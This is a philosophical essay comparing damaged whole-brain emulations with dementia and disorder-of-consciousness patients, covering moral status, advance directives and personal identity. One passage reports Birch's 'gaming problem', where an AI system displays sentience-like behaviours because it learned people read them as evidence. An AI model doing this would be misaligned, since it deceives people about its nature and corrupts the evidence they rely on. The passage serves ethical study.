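If a team discovered signs of experience in what it had taken for a failed program, its urgent task would be to find out whether the experiences are bad. If they are, resolving never to switch the program off could prolong the harm.

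### Bare experience and the right to life

Levy and Savulescu (2009), in *Moral significance of phenomenal consciousness*, go further and argue that experience alone doesn't give a being a right to life. They use the philosopher Ned Block's distinction between phenomenal consciousness and access consciousness. Information is access conscious when it is available to the systems that reason, plan and control action. The two kinds of consciousness normally occur together, but after brain damage one might occur without the other.

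Levy and Savulescu use the term "moral patient" for a being that can have pleasant or unpleasant experiences. Others must take its welfare into account and may not hurt it without good reason. Levy and Savulescu think that most animals have this status, and that killing such a being painlessly needs little justification. A right to life, as they understand it, is much more demanding. Trivial interests can never outweigh it, no matter how many people have them, although important enough goods can.

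They argue that a being has this right only if it cares how its life goes, and not just how it feels at the moment. It must be able to think of itself as lasting through time, remember its past, make plans and have preferences about its future. This requires self-consciousness, and probably also that information stays available long enough to link one mental state with later ones. They accept that patients who follow instructions in a scanner probably have some access consciousness, but they don't think this shows self-consciousness. Levy (2009) therefore concludes in *What Difference Does Consciousness Make?* that the scans should change the debate about these patients' moral status very little.

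Memory would therefore matter a great deal to how a damaged emulation should be treated. If it could feel pain but lost every thought within a few seconds, its operators would have to protect it from pain but might have no duty to keep it running. Levy and Savulescu do think there is good reason to keep a patient alive if she is likely to recover the abilities she has lost. It isn't clear whether the same reason applies to an emulation with a repairable memory fault, because if its memory has never worked, repairing it would be more like helping a child develop than helping a patient recover.

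The comparison with children also shows why many people will reject this account. A newborn can't make plans or think of itself as lasting through time, yet hardly anyone believes that killing one painlessly needs little justification. We could explain this by the baby's potential, or by its being human, but either explanation adds something to the account. Someone could accept that experience gives a being moral status and still think experience gives more protection than Levy and Savulescu allow.

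### Birch's precautions

These arguments suppose that we know whether a patient or an emulation has experiences. In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2024) considers what to do when we don't. The book opens with the case of Kate Bainbridge, who developed inflammation of the brain and spinal cord at 26. For about five months she had cycles of sleep and waking but didn't respond to anyone. Her carers presumed she was unconscious and never explained her feeding tube to her. When she could communicate again, using a keyboard, she described how frightening it had been to have her mouth suctioned, and said she had tried to hold her breath to escape the pain.

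Birch proposes that we take precautions for any "sentience candidate". A system is a sentience candidate if it meets two conditions:

- The evidence implies a realistic possibility of sentience, which it would be irresponsible to ignore in decisions that affect the system.
- The evidence is rich enough for people to identify risks to the system's welfare and to design and assess precautions.

A system that does not yet qualify as a candidate is an "investigation priority" if further research could plausibly show that it does, and if human activity affects it in ways that might call for precautions.

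Birch suggests that doctors treat apparent signs of pain in patients with disorders of consciousness as they would in a conscious patient, and give pain relief, whatever the diagnosis. He thinks every important clinical decision should allow for a realistic possibility that the patient has good or bad experiences. He would have doctors stop using the line between the vegetative and minimally conscious states to decide about treatment, and consider each patient's best interests in detail. He does not assume that the patient will recover.

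Precautions must be proportionate to the risk, and Birch wants informed, inclusive democratic processes, such as citizens' panels, to decide what is proportionate. That would ease the conflict of interest for teams that have to pay for their own emulations' upkeep. His approach also requires more evidence than Sandberg's presumption does. The fact that an emulation is a copy of a conscious brain might well help make it a sentience candidate, but a copy with unknown faults in unknown places might only be an investigation priority.

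Birch warns that emulations of animal brains could be sentient without being impressively intelligent. He also proposes that a neural organoid, a small piece of brain tissue grown from stem cells, would be a sentience candidate if it had a working brainstem, or an artificial equivalent, that regulated arousal and produced cycles of sleep and waking. His proposal is about living tissue, so applying it to a wholly digital emulation is a further step. If we do apply it, an emulation with a working model of the brainstem would qualify even if much of its cortex was missing. An emulation without one might still qualify on other grounds, because the proposal gives only a sufficient condition.

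He also warns of what he calls the gaming problem. If an AI system or its designer learns which behaviours people treat as signs of sentience, the system may show those behaviours for that reason alone, and they lose their value as evidence. An emulation that winces because of its copied pain circuits isn't gaming anything. But if its speech system failed and the builders replaced that system with a language model trained on the original person's letters, its complaints and its assurances that it was fine would both be very weak evidence of how it felt.

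Birch also thinks that regulation should run ahead of current technology and companies should need a licence for work that creates even a small risk of producing an artificial sentience candidate. A laboratory emulating a brain for some other purpose could therefore need a licence.

### Two damaged emulations

An emulation might barely be able to think, with no language and no memory beyond a few seconds, but have a working pain system that is constantly active. If functionalism is true and the emulation dimly feels this pain, it is comparable to a patient in a minimally conscious state who is in pain. If experience is what matters, its operators have an urgent duty to relieve the pain, and its lack of intelligence doesn't justify delay. If they can't relieve it, then by Kahane and Savulescu's argument, they have a reason to stop the emulation, and Levy and Savulescu would say that it has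 no right to life that forbids this.

An articulate emulation might remember the original's childhood, make plans and ask its operators not to delete it, even though its builders left out a chemical process that, according to a respected theory, is necessary for experience. No patient is an obvious counterpart to this emulation, because we take it for granted that anyone who can talk and plan like this is conscious. *Computer consciousness and ethics*, a blog post from Oxford, explains that accounts of moral status usually start from healthy human adults, who have both experiences and self-consciousness, so they give little guidance about a being that has only one of them.

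If the articulate emulation has no experiences, the view that only experience matters implies that deleting it wrongs nobody, even though it asked not to be deleted. But its operators don't know whether it has any. If they think there is a 90 per cent chance that the barely thinking emulation has experiences and a 10 per cent chance that the articulate one does, pain relief is more urgent for the barely thinking emulation. On Levy and Savulescu's account, however, painlessly deleting that emulation would probably do it little harm, whereas deleting the articulate one would carry a 10 per cent risk of killing someone with a full right to life. The articulate emulation may therefore have the stronger claim to be kept, even though it is much less likely to be conscious.

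### Whether something could matter without experience

The articulate emulation also raises a doubt about the whole view. It has goals and makes decisions, and some people will think this is enough for it to matter, whether or not it feels anything. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen defends a version of this idea in *Once More Without Feeling*. He argues that an agent could be autonomous without being a welfare subject, a being whose life can go well or badly for it. He thinks we might still have to respect such an agent's autonomy. If researchers rewrote the articulate emulation's memories after it refused, they might wrong it even if this couldn't make its life any worse.

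A defender of the experience view can reply that we respect people's choices because it matters to them what happens, and that nothing matters to a being with no experiences. Such a being may produce the words "I refuse" and follow a plan, but a chess program has goals in that sense too. This reply is appealing, but it comes close to assuming its conclusion. Mogensen describes an agent far more sophisticated than a chess program, and the question is whether anything can matter to such an agent in a sense that doesn't involve feeling.

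The forum post *Ethics without sentience* describes two more objections, from the philosopher François Kammerer. The first is that if materialism is true, there may be no definite fact about whether some systems are conscious, whereas moral status has to be definite. The second is that we value experience because of introspection, which may be unreliable. Pain seems obviously bad from the inside, but on some materialist theories, introspection systematically misrepresents what experience is. If so, we shouldn't rely on it as evidence that experience has a special value.

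The objection about definite facts seems the weaker of the two. Adulthood has no sharp beginning either, but it still makes a moral difference, and we manage by drawing a cautious line. The objection about introspection is harder to answer. We might be wrong about what pain is and still be right that it is bad, just as people knew that fevers were bad long before they understood them. But if we don't know what makes pain bad, we can't be sure that only conscious beings have states that are bad in the same way. This gives us much more reason to doubt that only experience matters than to doubt that suffering matters.

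Permanently vegetative patients seem to be a counterexample to this view. *Consciousness and the ethics of human brain organoid research* notes that people generally think these patients have some moral status, even though they believe the patients are unconscious. One explanation is that the patients used to be persons. Levy and Savulescu accept that having been a person may entitle someone to respectful treatment, just as we think the dead ought to be buried. This reason wouldn't apply to an emulation that had never had experiences, although its operators might owe some respect to the person whose brain they had copied.

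Even if Mogensen is right, autonomy would protect few badly damaged emulations, because most of them couldn't make and carry out their own plans. It would help the articulate one, whose operators would then have reason to hesitate before deleting it both because it might have experiences after all and because it might matter without them. Only the first reason applies to the barely thinking emulation, so its protection depends on whether it really feels pain.

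## The view that mental capacities and the earlier self matter: lessons from dementia

People with advanced dementia usually still have experiences, but many philosophers think those caring for them should consider more than how their days feel and how to improve them. Some point to what a patient can still do with her mind, such as make plans or care about her family. Others point to the person she was before the illness, who may have held firm views about how her life should end. A damaged emulation raises both issues, because it may lack the same abilities and because it comes from a scan of someone who already had a life and opinions.

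### Margo's directive

Much of the debate concerns one patient. As a medical student, the neurosurgeon Andrew Firlik met a woman named Margo who had Alzheimer's disease. She painted the same picture every day and seemed to read her mystery novel in no particular order, and Firlik thought her one of the happiest people he had ever known. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin took up her case in *Life's Dominion* (1993). As *The Importance of Being Important* (2009) recounts, he supposed that Margo had signed an advance directive years earlier, while fully competent, and asked whether others should now follow it. *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives* considers a case in which she catches pneumonia. Antibiotic tablets could extend her life, but her directive forbids life-prolonging treatment. Dworkin thought ignoring the directive would be crueller than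 withholding the tablets, though withholding them also seems cruel.

Dworkin based one of his arguments on a distinction between experiential and critical interests, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* explains. An experiential interest is an interest in having enjoyable experiences and avoiding unpleasant ones. It lapses when the enjoyment is no longer possible, so nobody owes a grown woman the dolls she wanted to play with as a child. A critical interest is an interest in getting what one values, whether or not one is there to enjoy it. If a sailor cared about his wooden boat, it makes sense to preserve it for his sake even after he dies. Margo's directive expresses a critical interest in not ending her life in a state she considered degrading. Dworkin held that she still has this interest, and that it remains more important than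 her pleasure in painting, although she no longer understands it.

His other argument, in *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (Dworkin 1986), begins by asking why we let people make decisions that are bad for them. One answer is that people usually know their own interests best. Dworkin rejected it because we also let people smoke when they themselves think they shouldn't. He argued instead that we respect autonomy because it lets each of us shape a whole life according to our own character and convictions. On this view, someone with serious dementia can no longer do this, so she has no right to have her present choices respected for the sake of autonomy, though others must still act in her best interests. The decisions she made while competent keep their force, which Dworkin called "precedent autonomy".

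Dworkin tested the idea on a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document refusing blood transfusions, even if he later begs for one. If he begs while he is in his right mind, the doctors should give him the blood, because he has changed his mind. But suppose the accident that made the transfusion necessary has also deranged him, and he will be appalled when he recovers to learn that he was given blood. Dworkin thought the transfusion would then violate his autonomy. The patient wants the blood just as much in both cases, but in the second he has lost the ability to revoke his earlier decision. A patient with permanent dementia therefore can't revoke her earlier refusal of treatment either. Dworkin accepted that her autonomy requires doctors to withhold treatment even if she pleads to live, a consequence he called austere. He allowed that there might be other reasons to treat her, such as humanity.

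Precedent autonomy has two limits that will matter for emulations. First, the patient must have actually made a decision in anticipation of her present circumstances. Her family can't invoke precedent autonomy by arguing that she was always energetic and would have hated this, although a court had accepted such reasoning. Second, the competent person and the demented one must be the same person. Dworkin conceded that he would have to abandon many of his arguments if they weren't.

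### The case for the patient as she is now

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser defended the present patient in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), arguing that others should sometimes disregard directives to hasten death when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives. In earlier work, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she pointed out that a decision made today can affect only the present and the future. It may be sad that Margo's earlier hopes for her life went unfulfilled, but letting her die of pneumonia doesn't change the past.

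Dworkin's sailor example is a partial answer. It suggests that a past wish can still count for something, but not how much, because keeping a boat afloat doesn't harm anyone, whereas following Margo's directive would deprive her of the rest of a life she enjoys. In practice, clinicians seem to side with Dresser. Walsh, in *Cognitive Transformation, Dementia, and the Moral Weight of Advance Directives*, reports that philosophers have mostly given decisive weight to preferences from the onset of dementia, while clinical practice favours what patients express later. She thinks the philosophers' view is inadequate.

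The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska accepts much of Dworkin's framework but denies that it has these consequences. In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), she disputes his claim that demented patients can't generate critical interests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dworkin's idea of autonomy combines two abilities that brain disease can separate: having genuine values and working out how to act on them. A woman in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease may care deeply about her family but be too confused to arrange a visit. Earlier in life she may have prized independence above everything and asked not to live with dementia. If she has since lost that commitment but still values her family, Jaworska thinks decisions should follow her present values, and a surrogate should do the planning she can't.

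Valuing something is more than liking it. A patient has a value if she believes that it is good to help other people, but not if she merely likes biscuits. Margo's cheerfulness therefore doesn't show whether she meets Jaworska's standard. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin would set a lower standard. She thinks a patient's exercise of will deserves protection if the patient can make choices and control her experiences by acting on them.

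Jaworska's argument seems stronger for patients who still value things. Dworkin thinks we should respect autonomy because people should be able to live by their own convictions. A confused woman who cares about her family still has convictions, and other people can help her live by them. The case of a patient who enjoys her days but no longer values anything is much less clear.

### McMahan on surviving as a fragment

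Jeff McMahan asks how much reason a person has to care about surviving into dementia at all. Lyreskog, in *Withering Minds*, sets out his position. McMahan thinks that each of us is an embodied mind, which continues to exist as long as enough of the same brain keeps working to sustain the capacity for consciousness. Margo is therefore the woman who signed the directive, and she will exist until her consciousness is permanently gone. But McMahan also thinks that our concern for our own future should depend on how strongly our present mind connects to our future one, through memories, beliefs and intentions, for example. In rough terms:

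interest in surviving = value of the future life × strength of the psychological links to it

Suppose Margo's next year will be happy, but she will remember nothing of today and pursue none of her current plans. Her psychological connection to her later self is weak, so her interest in living through that year is small. By the same reasoning, someone at the onset of Alzheimer's disease should care less than usual about what happens to her in its last stages. McMahan describes the late-stage patient as "merely a fragment" of the earlier self.

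When the wishes of the earlier self and the later one conflict, McMahan favours the earlier one if the later one is no longer a person. He uses "person" for a being with certain mental capacities, a usage that Eva Kittay and other critics of capacity views reject. In his view, the earlier self was rational and autonomous, and her interests belong to the longer and more unified part of the life. But if the weak links between the two selves give Margo little stake in her future, they also give the woman who signed the directive less of a stake in what happens to Margo. Jaworska has argued that the later patient's interest in staying alive can outweigh even a fairly serious interest in how one's life story ends, because a few years of dementia do only limited damage to the story of a successful life.

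Lyreskog challenges McMahan with an invented patient called Fenix, who is bedridden and semi-conscious with advanced Alzheimer's disease. Over three years, an experimental treatment regrows his brain tissue until he is as sharp as other 68-year-olds, but his old memories, values and relationships are permanently lost. McMahan's account implies that Fenix has survived, because his brain never stopped sustaining consciousness, but that before his illness he had little reason to care about surviving in this way. Lyreskog finds that odd and concludes that the original Fenix didn't survive. He would add a second condition for survival, that the patient keeps his deeper personality, values and relationships, though not necessarily his memories.

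### What makes a patient seem like someone else

Many philosophers have tied personal identity to memory. In *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, Strohminger and Nichols (2015) investigated which losses make patients seem like different people to those close to them. They recruited 248 volunteers through online support groups, about three-quarters of whom described a spouse or partner. Of the patients, 114 had Alzheimer's disease; 76 had frontotemporal dementia, which can make people dishonest, tactless and unfeeling; and 58 had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly affects movement.

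The volunteers rated the patient's symptoms and how far the patient had changed on a long list of traits. From this list the researchers took the 15 traits most closely related to morality, such as honesty and compassion, and the 15 least related to it, such as curiosity and humour. Four more questions, including whether the patient ever seemed like a stranger, measured perceived identity. On a five-point scale, volunteers rated their sense that the patient was "still the same person underneath" at an average of 4.2 for ALS, 3.4 for Alzheimer's disease and 3.0 for frontotemporal dementia. The three diseases disrupted daily life about equally, so severity doesn't explain the difference.

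Strohminger and Nichols then used a statistical model to separate the effects of the losses. Moral change was by far the strongest predictor of perceived identity change. Its standardised coefficient was 0.73, meaning that, with the other losses held constant, a patient one standard deviation higher on moral change would score 0.73 standard deviations higher on identity change. Language loss had a coefficient of 0.15. Memory loss, depression and changes in non-moral traits had no measurable effect.

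This doesn't quite show that memory is irrelevant. When the researchers analysed the Alzheimer's patients separately, the coefficient for memory loss was 0.28, which was not statistically significant but would matter if it were real. Both sets of ratings for each patient also came from the same volunteer, and a wife who feels she is living with a stranger may judge her husband's honesty more harshly. Above all, the study measured perceived identity, so it can show when relatives feel that someone has gone, but not whether he has gone or what anyone owes him.

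The finding is still useful to people who build and test emulations. Sandberg and Bostrom mention the original's memories and skills in their criterion for an individual emulation. A copy could meet that criterion and still seem like a stranger to its family if it had lost the original's kindness. In the same study, relationships deteriorated when the patient no longer seemed like the same person. A family that feels no connection to an emulation may not defend it when its operators want to reuse its server.

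### Whether lucid episodes reveal hidden abilities

Judging what a patient has lost is harder if some of it can come back. Relatives sometimes describe a person with advanced dementia who suddenly talks sensibly, perhaps for the first time in months. Peterson, Clapp and colleagues (2022), in *Is There a Difference Between Terminal Lucidity and Paradoxical Lucidity?*, define paradoxical lucidity as communication or connectedness in someone presumed to have lost these abilities to a progressive brain disease. They treat terminal lucidity, which occurs shortly before death, as a special case.

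Most reported episodes of lucidity don't happen at the deathbed. *Early Descriptions of Family Caregivers' Experiences With Unexpected Lucidity* (Kim, Griffin and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey in which 62 per cent of caregivers had witnessed an episode. Only a tenth of the episodes came within a week of death, and 71 per cent lasted less than half an hour. The survey relied on caregivers' memories, whereas *A Multi-Site Prospective Study of Paradoxical Lucidity in Moderate to Severe Dementia* (Tollock, Leontovich and colleagues, 2025) used logs that caregivers kept. Of 151 caregivers, 93 reported a total of 267 lucid events. Old memories returned in about 35 per cent of the events and practical abilities in about 28 per cent. Possible triggers included music, anniversaries and changes of medication.

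If a woman correctly names a childhood friend whom she hasn't recognised for years, some trace of that memory must have survived, because her brain can't have rebuilt it from nothing in half an hour. Lucid episodes would therefore be good evidence, if the reports are accurate, that dementia can block access to abilities without destroying them. But the evidence is thin. Tollock and colleagues enrolled only 10.7 per cent of eligible patients, and families who had already seen something remarkable may have been keener to join. The log recorded what caregivers perceived, and a hopeful daughter may read more into a few words than a stranger would. Griffin and Eldadah (2021) say in *Advancing the Science on Unexpected Episodes of Clarity and Lucidity* that the mechanisms are poorly understood. The review *Lucidity* drew on just 19 texts from 30 years. It seems reasonable to believe that some patients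 retain more than they can usually show, but a brief recovery doesn't show that the whole earlier mind is intact, and nobody knows how many patients retain more or how much they retain.

It also isn't obvious that a lucid patient regains her authority. If Margo said clearly one afternoon that she wanted to live, many people would set aside her directive. Dworkin considered patients who are lucid from time to time and want quite different things each time. He denied that they have the capacity for autonomy "periodically", because that capacity is the ability to give structure to a continuing life. His argument is persuasive for patients who contradict themselves, but less so for a patient whose wishes are the same each time she is lucid.

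An emulation's operators would have better evidence than caregivers do about whether forgotten memories are still stored. If an emulation had worked well and then could no longer recall its memories, they could compare its present state with an earlier saved one, without needing to know how brains encode memories. If the connections that had changed during learning were still the same, the memories would probably still be there, and the fault would lie in retrieving them. That would be a strong reason to attempt a repair before doing anything irreversible. An emulation that had never worked properly would have no healthy earlier state to compare with, and any memory the scan failed to capture wouldn't be stored in it.

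### An emulation impaired from its first moment

The philosophers in this debate wrote about patients, so we have to infer what their accounts imply for emulations. Suppose a retired judge signs a directive that nobody should keep her emulation running if it can't think clearly. The scan then destroys her brain. The emulation can't follow a conversation or remember the last ten minutes, but it seems to enjoy music and brightens when people speak to it.

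According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the usual approach in medicine depends on whether the patient was ever competent. If she was, doctors follow her advance directive or, without one, try to work out what she would have decided. If she never was, there is no autonomous decision to reconstruct, so they do what is best for her. The judge's emulation has never been competent itself, so it counts as a formerly competent patient only if it is the same person as the judge, who was competent.

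On McMahan's account, the emulation isn't the judge, because his criterion requires the physical continuity of a brain, and the judge's brain no longer exists. A theory that bases identity on psychological continuity could allow her to survive as an emulation, but only if enough of her psychology carried over, and in this case very little did. Dworkin believed that identity survives even the most serious dementia. This is easy to accept in Margo's case, because she has the same body and brain as the woman who signed the directive, but the emulation has neither the judge's body nor her brain. The authority of the judge's directive would have to come from psychological continuity, so it would be weakest over the badly damaged copies it was meant for.

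If the emulation isn't the same person as the judge, precedent autonomy doesn't apply, and the directive is one person's instruction about another's life. The judge may still have a critical interest in there being no confused copy of her in the world, as the sailor had in his boat. But that interest doesn't give her authority over the emulation's life. Parents have critical interests in how their children's lives go, and few people think this entitles them to have a disabled child refused antibiotics.

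Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock suggested another source of authority. In their view, someone who ceases to exist by turning into a nonperson keeps "something like a property right" over that nonperson, much as people can decide what happens to their corpses. The judge's directive might bind on this basis even if the emulation isn't her. But a corpse, unlike a conscious successor, can't enjoy music, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that extending such rights to conscious successors is controversial. The emulation is even harder to see as the judge's remains, because other people built it from a record of her brain.

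The case for following the directive is much stronger before anyone starts the emulation, when it only restricts what others may do with the judge's scan and no emulation exists whose interests could conflict with hers. She could insist that technicians test the model's parts separately and never run a copy that fails. Once a copy is running and seems to be enjoying itself, following the same directive could mean stopping it against its own interests.

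Without a binding directive, the operators would have to consider what is good for the emulation. For Dresser, this means its present pleasures and discomforts. Jaworska would also ask whether it values anything. If it has inherited the judge's love of fairness without the memory or reasoning to apply it, a surrogate should give weight to this value as the emulation's own. The judge's letters and diaries could help the surrogate understand the emulation, without giving the judge a veto over its life. On McMahan's account, as on Levy and Savulescu's, an emulation with so little memory has only a weak claim to be kept running.

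It is harder to say whether the emulation has an interest in being repaired. Hershenov (2016), writing for the advocacy group University Faculty for Life, objects that Dworkin's two kinds of interest give a demented patient no interest in a cure. The objection is stronger for this emulation. It has never formed critical interests, and music already satisfies its experiential ones, so Dworkin's categories seem to imply that it would gain little from a working mind. Yet most people would think that a contented child with a treatable brain disease had much to gain from a cure. The method of repair may also matter. Helping the emulation's memory to develop would be treatment, but overwriting it with a better copy of the judge might replace it, which is what Lyreskog thinks happened to Fenix.

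### An emulation that deteriorates

Suppose the judge's emulation works well at first. It remembers her career, makes friends and spends two years writing a book. Then a fault spreads through the model, and the emulation gradually becomes as confused as the one that never worked.

This case is much closer to Margo's. The emulation was competent and could have written its own directive. Whether or not it was ever the judge, it is presumably the same individual who wrote the half-finished book. Dworkin's argument would then support following its directive, and Dresser's and Jaworska's replies would apply just as they do to patients. McMahan's account would need some adjustment before it could apply, because the operators may have moved the emulation between computers, and it isn't clear what should replace the physical continuity of a brain.

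The judge's own directive is less important here. If the emulation revoked it while competent, the revocation should stand, because by then the emulation was running its own life. If it remembered signing the directive and said it still agreed, the directive became its own. The case is harder if the emulation knew about the directive for two years and neither confirmed nor revoked it. It may have endorsed the directive, or it may have avoided thinking about it, as many people do with their wills. The operators could prevent this uncertainty by asking the emulation about the directive soon after it starts, and again from time to time.

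The directive's wording would also need care. Someone who signs an ordinary living will refusing a ventilator in case of dementia isn't considering life as software, so by Dworkin's standard the will wouldn't cover an emulation. Even a directive that mentions emulation may be vague about the damage that occurs. Barzun (2023), in *Alzheimer's, Advance Directives, and Interpretive Authority*, generally supports enforcing directives but thinks that when one is vague, the patient's proxy may reassess the life as a whole, including what the demented character adds to it. An emulation's proxy might reasonably decide that a happy but muddled final year did the life no harm.

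If the operators expect to repair an impaired emulation within a month, it is like the temporarily deranged Jehovah's Witness, and a confused plea for deletion shouldn't override what it wanted while competent. The operators might also have a saved copy from before the fault, which they could run and consult. No doctor can show the earlier Margo her later life of painting and ask whether she still stands by her directive. Consulting the copy would answer a common objection to directives, that people can't judge a condition they have never been in. But if the impaired emulation keeps running, the healthy copy is a second emulation giving its opinion about the life of the first.

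### When the scanned person is still alive

The same difficulty arises if scanning leaves the original person unharmed. The judge goes home after her scan while her emulation runs in a laboratory, and both remember signing the directive. Under the philosopher Derek Parfit's psychological criterion, which Lyreskog quotes, a later person is the same as an earlier one only if the continuity between them hasn't taken a "branching" form. Here the continuity has branched, and the judge at home has the better claim to be the person who signed, so the emulation is somebody else even if it is a perfect copy.

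While both are competent, the judge has no right to decide whether the emulation lives, and a directive she signed earlier doesn't give her that right when the emulation loses its capacity. Her directive may be good evidence of what the emulation used to want, since the two shared every value until the day of the scan, but that evidence weakens the longer they live separate lives. If she later changes her mind about dementia, this doesn't revoke a directive the emulation wrote or adopted for itself. An emulation impaired from the start never wanted anything as a competent adult, so her views are at most a guide to what might please it.

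A rule against branching could make one directive binding and another not, even when the emulations are in exactly the same condition. Suppose two laboratories run equally confused emulations of two people who left identical directives. The first person died during the scan, and the second is still alive. The rule could make only the first directive binding. It is hard to believe that what we owe an emulation depends on whether the original body survived. Parfit thought that what matters is the psychological continuity that usually goes with identity, not identity itself. On that view the two directives have equal force, because the links to the person who signed are equally strong in both cases. In badly damaged emulations those links would be weak, so neither directive could justify very much.

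The living judge might still be the best surrogate available, because nobody else knows as well what the emulation once cared about. But she would also have an unusual conflict of interest, since she may be paying for its upkeep and may find it humiliating that a confused version of herself is receiving visitors. Hospitals already watch for relatives who stand to gain from a patient's death, and the emulation's operators would have the same reason to ask someone independent to check her decisions.

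## The view that patients' protection does not carry over to emulations

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* points out that the law limits what researchers may do to people with the most severe cognitive disabilities, even if these people can understand the research and consent to it no better than a non-human primate can. If protection depended only on a being's capacities, we would have to protect the person and the primate equally. Some philosophers accept that. Others think it would be terribly wrong to perform painful, dangerous and useless experiments on a human being who can't consent, and that no argument should persuade us otherwise. If people's protection depends on something besides their capacities, an emulation could have exactly the same capacities as a patient and still lack that protection.

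### Birth and belonging

The philosopher Eva Kittay (2021) argues in *Why Human Difference is Critical to a Conception of Moral Standing* that being born of two human beings, in a condition that supports life, is enough for full moral status. On this view, a patient who can't reason or communicate has the same moral status as her doctor, and she doesn't need any particular capacity to justify it.

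Kittay's view contradicts the premise that a patient's moral status depends on his functional profile. If the man who follows a mirror with his eyes has full moral status because he is human, an emulation doesn't acquire that status by doing the equivalent. But being born human is only a sufficient condition for moral status, so an emulation could still have it for another reason. Kittay thinks we must understand what matters in human lives before we can understand our duties to nonhuman beings, but she doesn't treat those duties as less important.

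Kittay's earlier work emphasised relationships. *Evaluation of E.F. Kittay's Framework on Cognitive Disabilities and Moral Status* quotes her description of a social relation as a place in a "matrix of relationships". A daughter has such a place before she has any abilities, and she keeps it if she loses them all.

Suppose a woman dies when technicians scan her brain, and the resulting emulation can't speak or recognise anyone. Her son visits it and calls it Mum. If she were unconscious in a hospital instead, she would still be his mother, whether or not she could respond to him. The emulation inherits her place in the family only if it is his mother, and that is most doubtful for badly damaged copies. It might instead get a place of its own, as an adopted child does, but only if somebody chose to adopt it.

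An unwanted emulation would have no such place. Relational views already face this difficulty with humans. *Discoursive Humanity as a Transcendental Basis for Cognitive (Dis)Ability Ethics and Policies* (2016) argues that neither Kittay's account nor McMahan's adequately supports its conclusions about severely disabled infants and infants without family support. Kittay can answer that an abandoned baby still belongs to the wider human community.

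Perhaps an emulation could belong to the human community too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* explain that for most philosophers who base moral status on humanity, being human isn't strictly biological but depends partly on affinities in appearance, behaviour and experience. A healthy emulation that joked and argued like everyone else might qualify. A damaged one would have few of these affinities. A patient may also have few, but she joined the community at birth and doesn't have to qualify again. An emulation that lived among people for years before it deteriorated might also keep its place.

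Simo Vehmas and Benjamin Curtis defend a narrower idea in *Profound Intellectual Disability and the Bestowment View of Moral Status* (2017). They think some profoundly disabled human beings may not be persons but deserve equal consideration because they stand in a special relation to persons. Coming from a person's brain can't by itself entitle the son's emulation to equal consideration. The emulation has an unusual relation to a person, his mother, but so does the scan on the laboratory's disk, and nobody owes the disk equal consideration.

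These accounts matter most for the right to life and the right not to be experimented on, and much less for pain. We try to spare laboratory mice pain without assuming they belong to our community, so an emulation that can suffer would have a claim to relief whether or not it belongs.

### Beings that might have been persons

The philosopher Shelly Kagan uses the idea of a "modal person" to give another explanation of why severely impaired human beings count for more than animals. David DeGrazia, who disagrees with the proposal, describes a modal person as someone who isn't a person but might have been one. No mouse fits this description, but a baby who loses most of her brain function to an infection does, because without the infection she would have grown up normally.

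Kagan's idea seems to favour emulations, because a confused emulation might have been a person if technicians had set one parameter correctly. However, the idea requires that the same individual could have been a person. McMahan's reply to Kagan, *On 'Modal Personism'* (2015), makes a related point about human beings. A person can survive in a severely impaired condition, but it does not follow that a person could have begun life with an organism that lacked the genes for a suitable brain. A faulty scan is a little like missing genes. If the scan lost half the connections, no settings could have made the emulation a person, and a better scan would arguably have produced a different emulation.

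So of two emulations in exactly the same condition, one might be a modal person because its fault lies in the settings, while the other is not, because its fault lies in the scan. It is hard to believe we owe them different things. DeGrazia raises the same doubt about two impaired infants, only one of whom could have been a person. He also compares a modal person to a kicker who misses a field goal and gets no points, even though he could have scored.

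Kagan's proposal therefore doesn't justify protecting patients but not emulations. If it works, it covers some emulations too, and most of the patients in this comparison don't need it because they actually were persons before they fell ill.

### Whether experience needs a living body

Patients are all alive, unlike an emulation on a computer, so comparing patients with each other can't show whether consciousness depends on life. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) that it probably does. He defends biological naturalism, the view that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them.

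Seth points out that simulating something doesn't usually produce it. Nothing gets wet inside a computer that forecasts rain. Computations are an exception, since a computer that simulates adding two numbers does add them. A digital copy of a brain is therefore sure to be conscious only if the right computation is enough for consciousness. Sandberg and Bostrom's distinction between emulation and simulation doesn't change this, because a weather model could reproduce every internal step of a storm without producing any rain.

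He doubts that computation is enough, partly because what a brain does is so hard to separate from what it is made of. Some of a neuron's electrical spikes seem to protect it from a build-up of damaging chemicals, so its signalling is tied to its metabolism. Nitric oxide, which neurons use as a messenger, passes freely through cell membranes, so an artificial replacement for a neuron would have to detect it in an impossibly large number of places.

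Seth also proposes a reason why life might matter. He thinks the brain constantly predicts the signals it will receive and corrects its predictions when they are wrong. Predictions about the outside world help us find out what is there, but predictions about the inside of the body mainly help to keep things like blood pressure within safe limits. On his account, emotions and moods come from this second kind of prediction, and so from the process of staying alive. Even single cells take part in that process by continually rebuilding themselves, which a computer does not do.

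If Seth is right that consciousness requires life, a patient with UWS meets a condition for consciousness that a flawless emulation of a healthy woman doesn't. This wouldn't show that the patient is conscious, because Seth doesn't claim that life is sufficient.

Functionalists usually reply with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a woman's neurons one at a time with silicon parts that respond to every input exactly as the neurons did. Her behavior stays the same throughout. Functionalists find it incredible that her experience could fade while she goes on describing it as vividly as ever, so they conclude that silicon can support experience. Seth reports two answers. Ned Block says the argument is circular, because if experience depends on living material, hers would change and she might not notice. Peter Godfrey-Smith doubts that silicon parts could ever respond exactly as neurons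 do.

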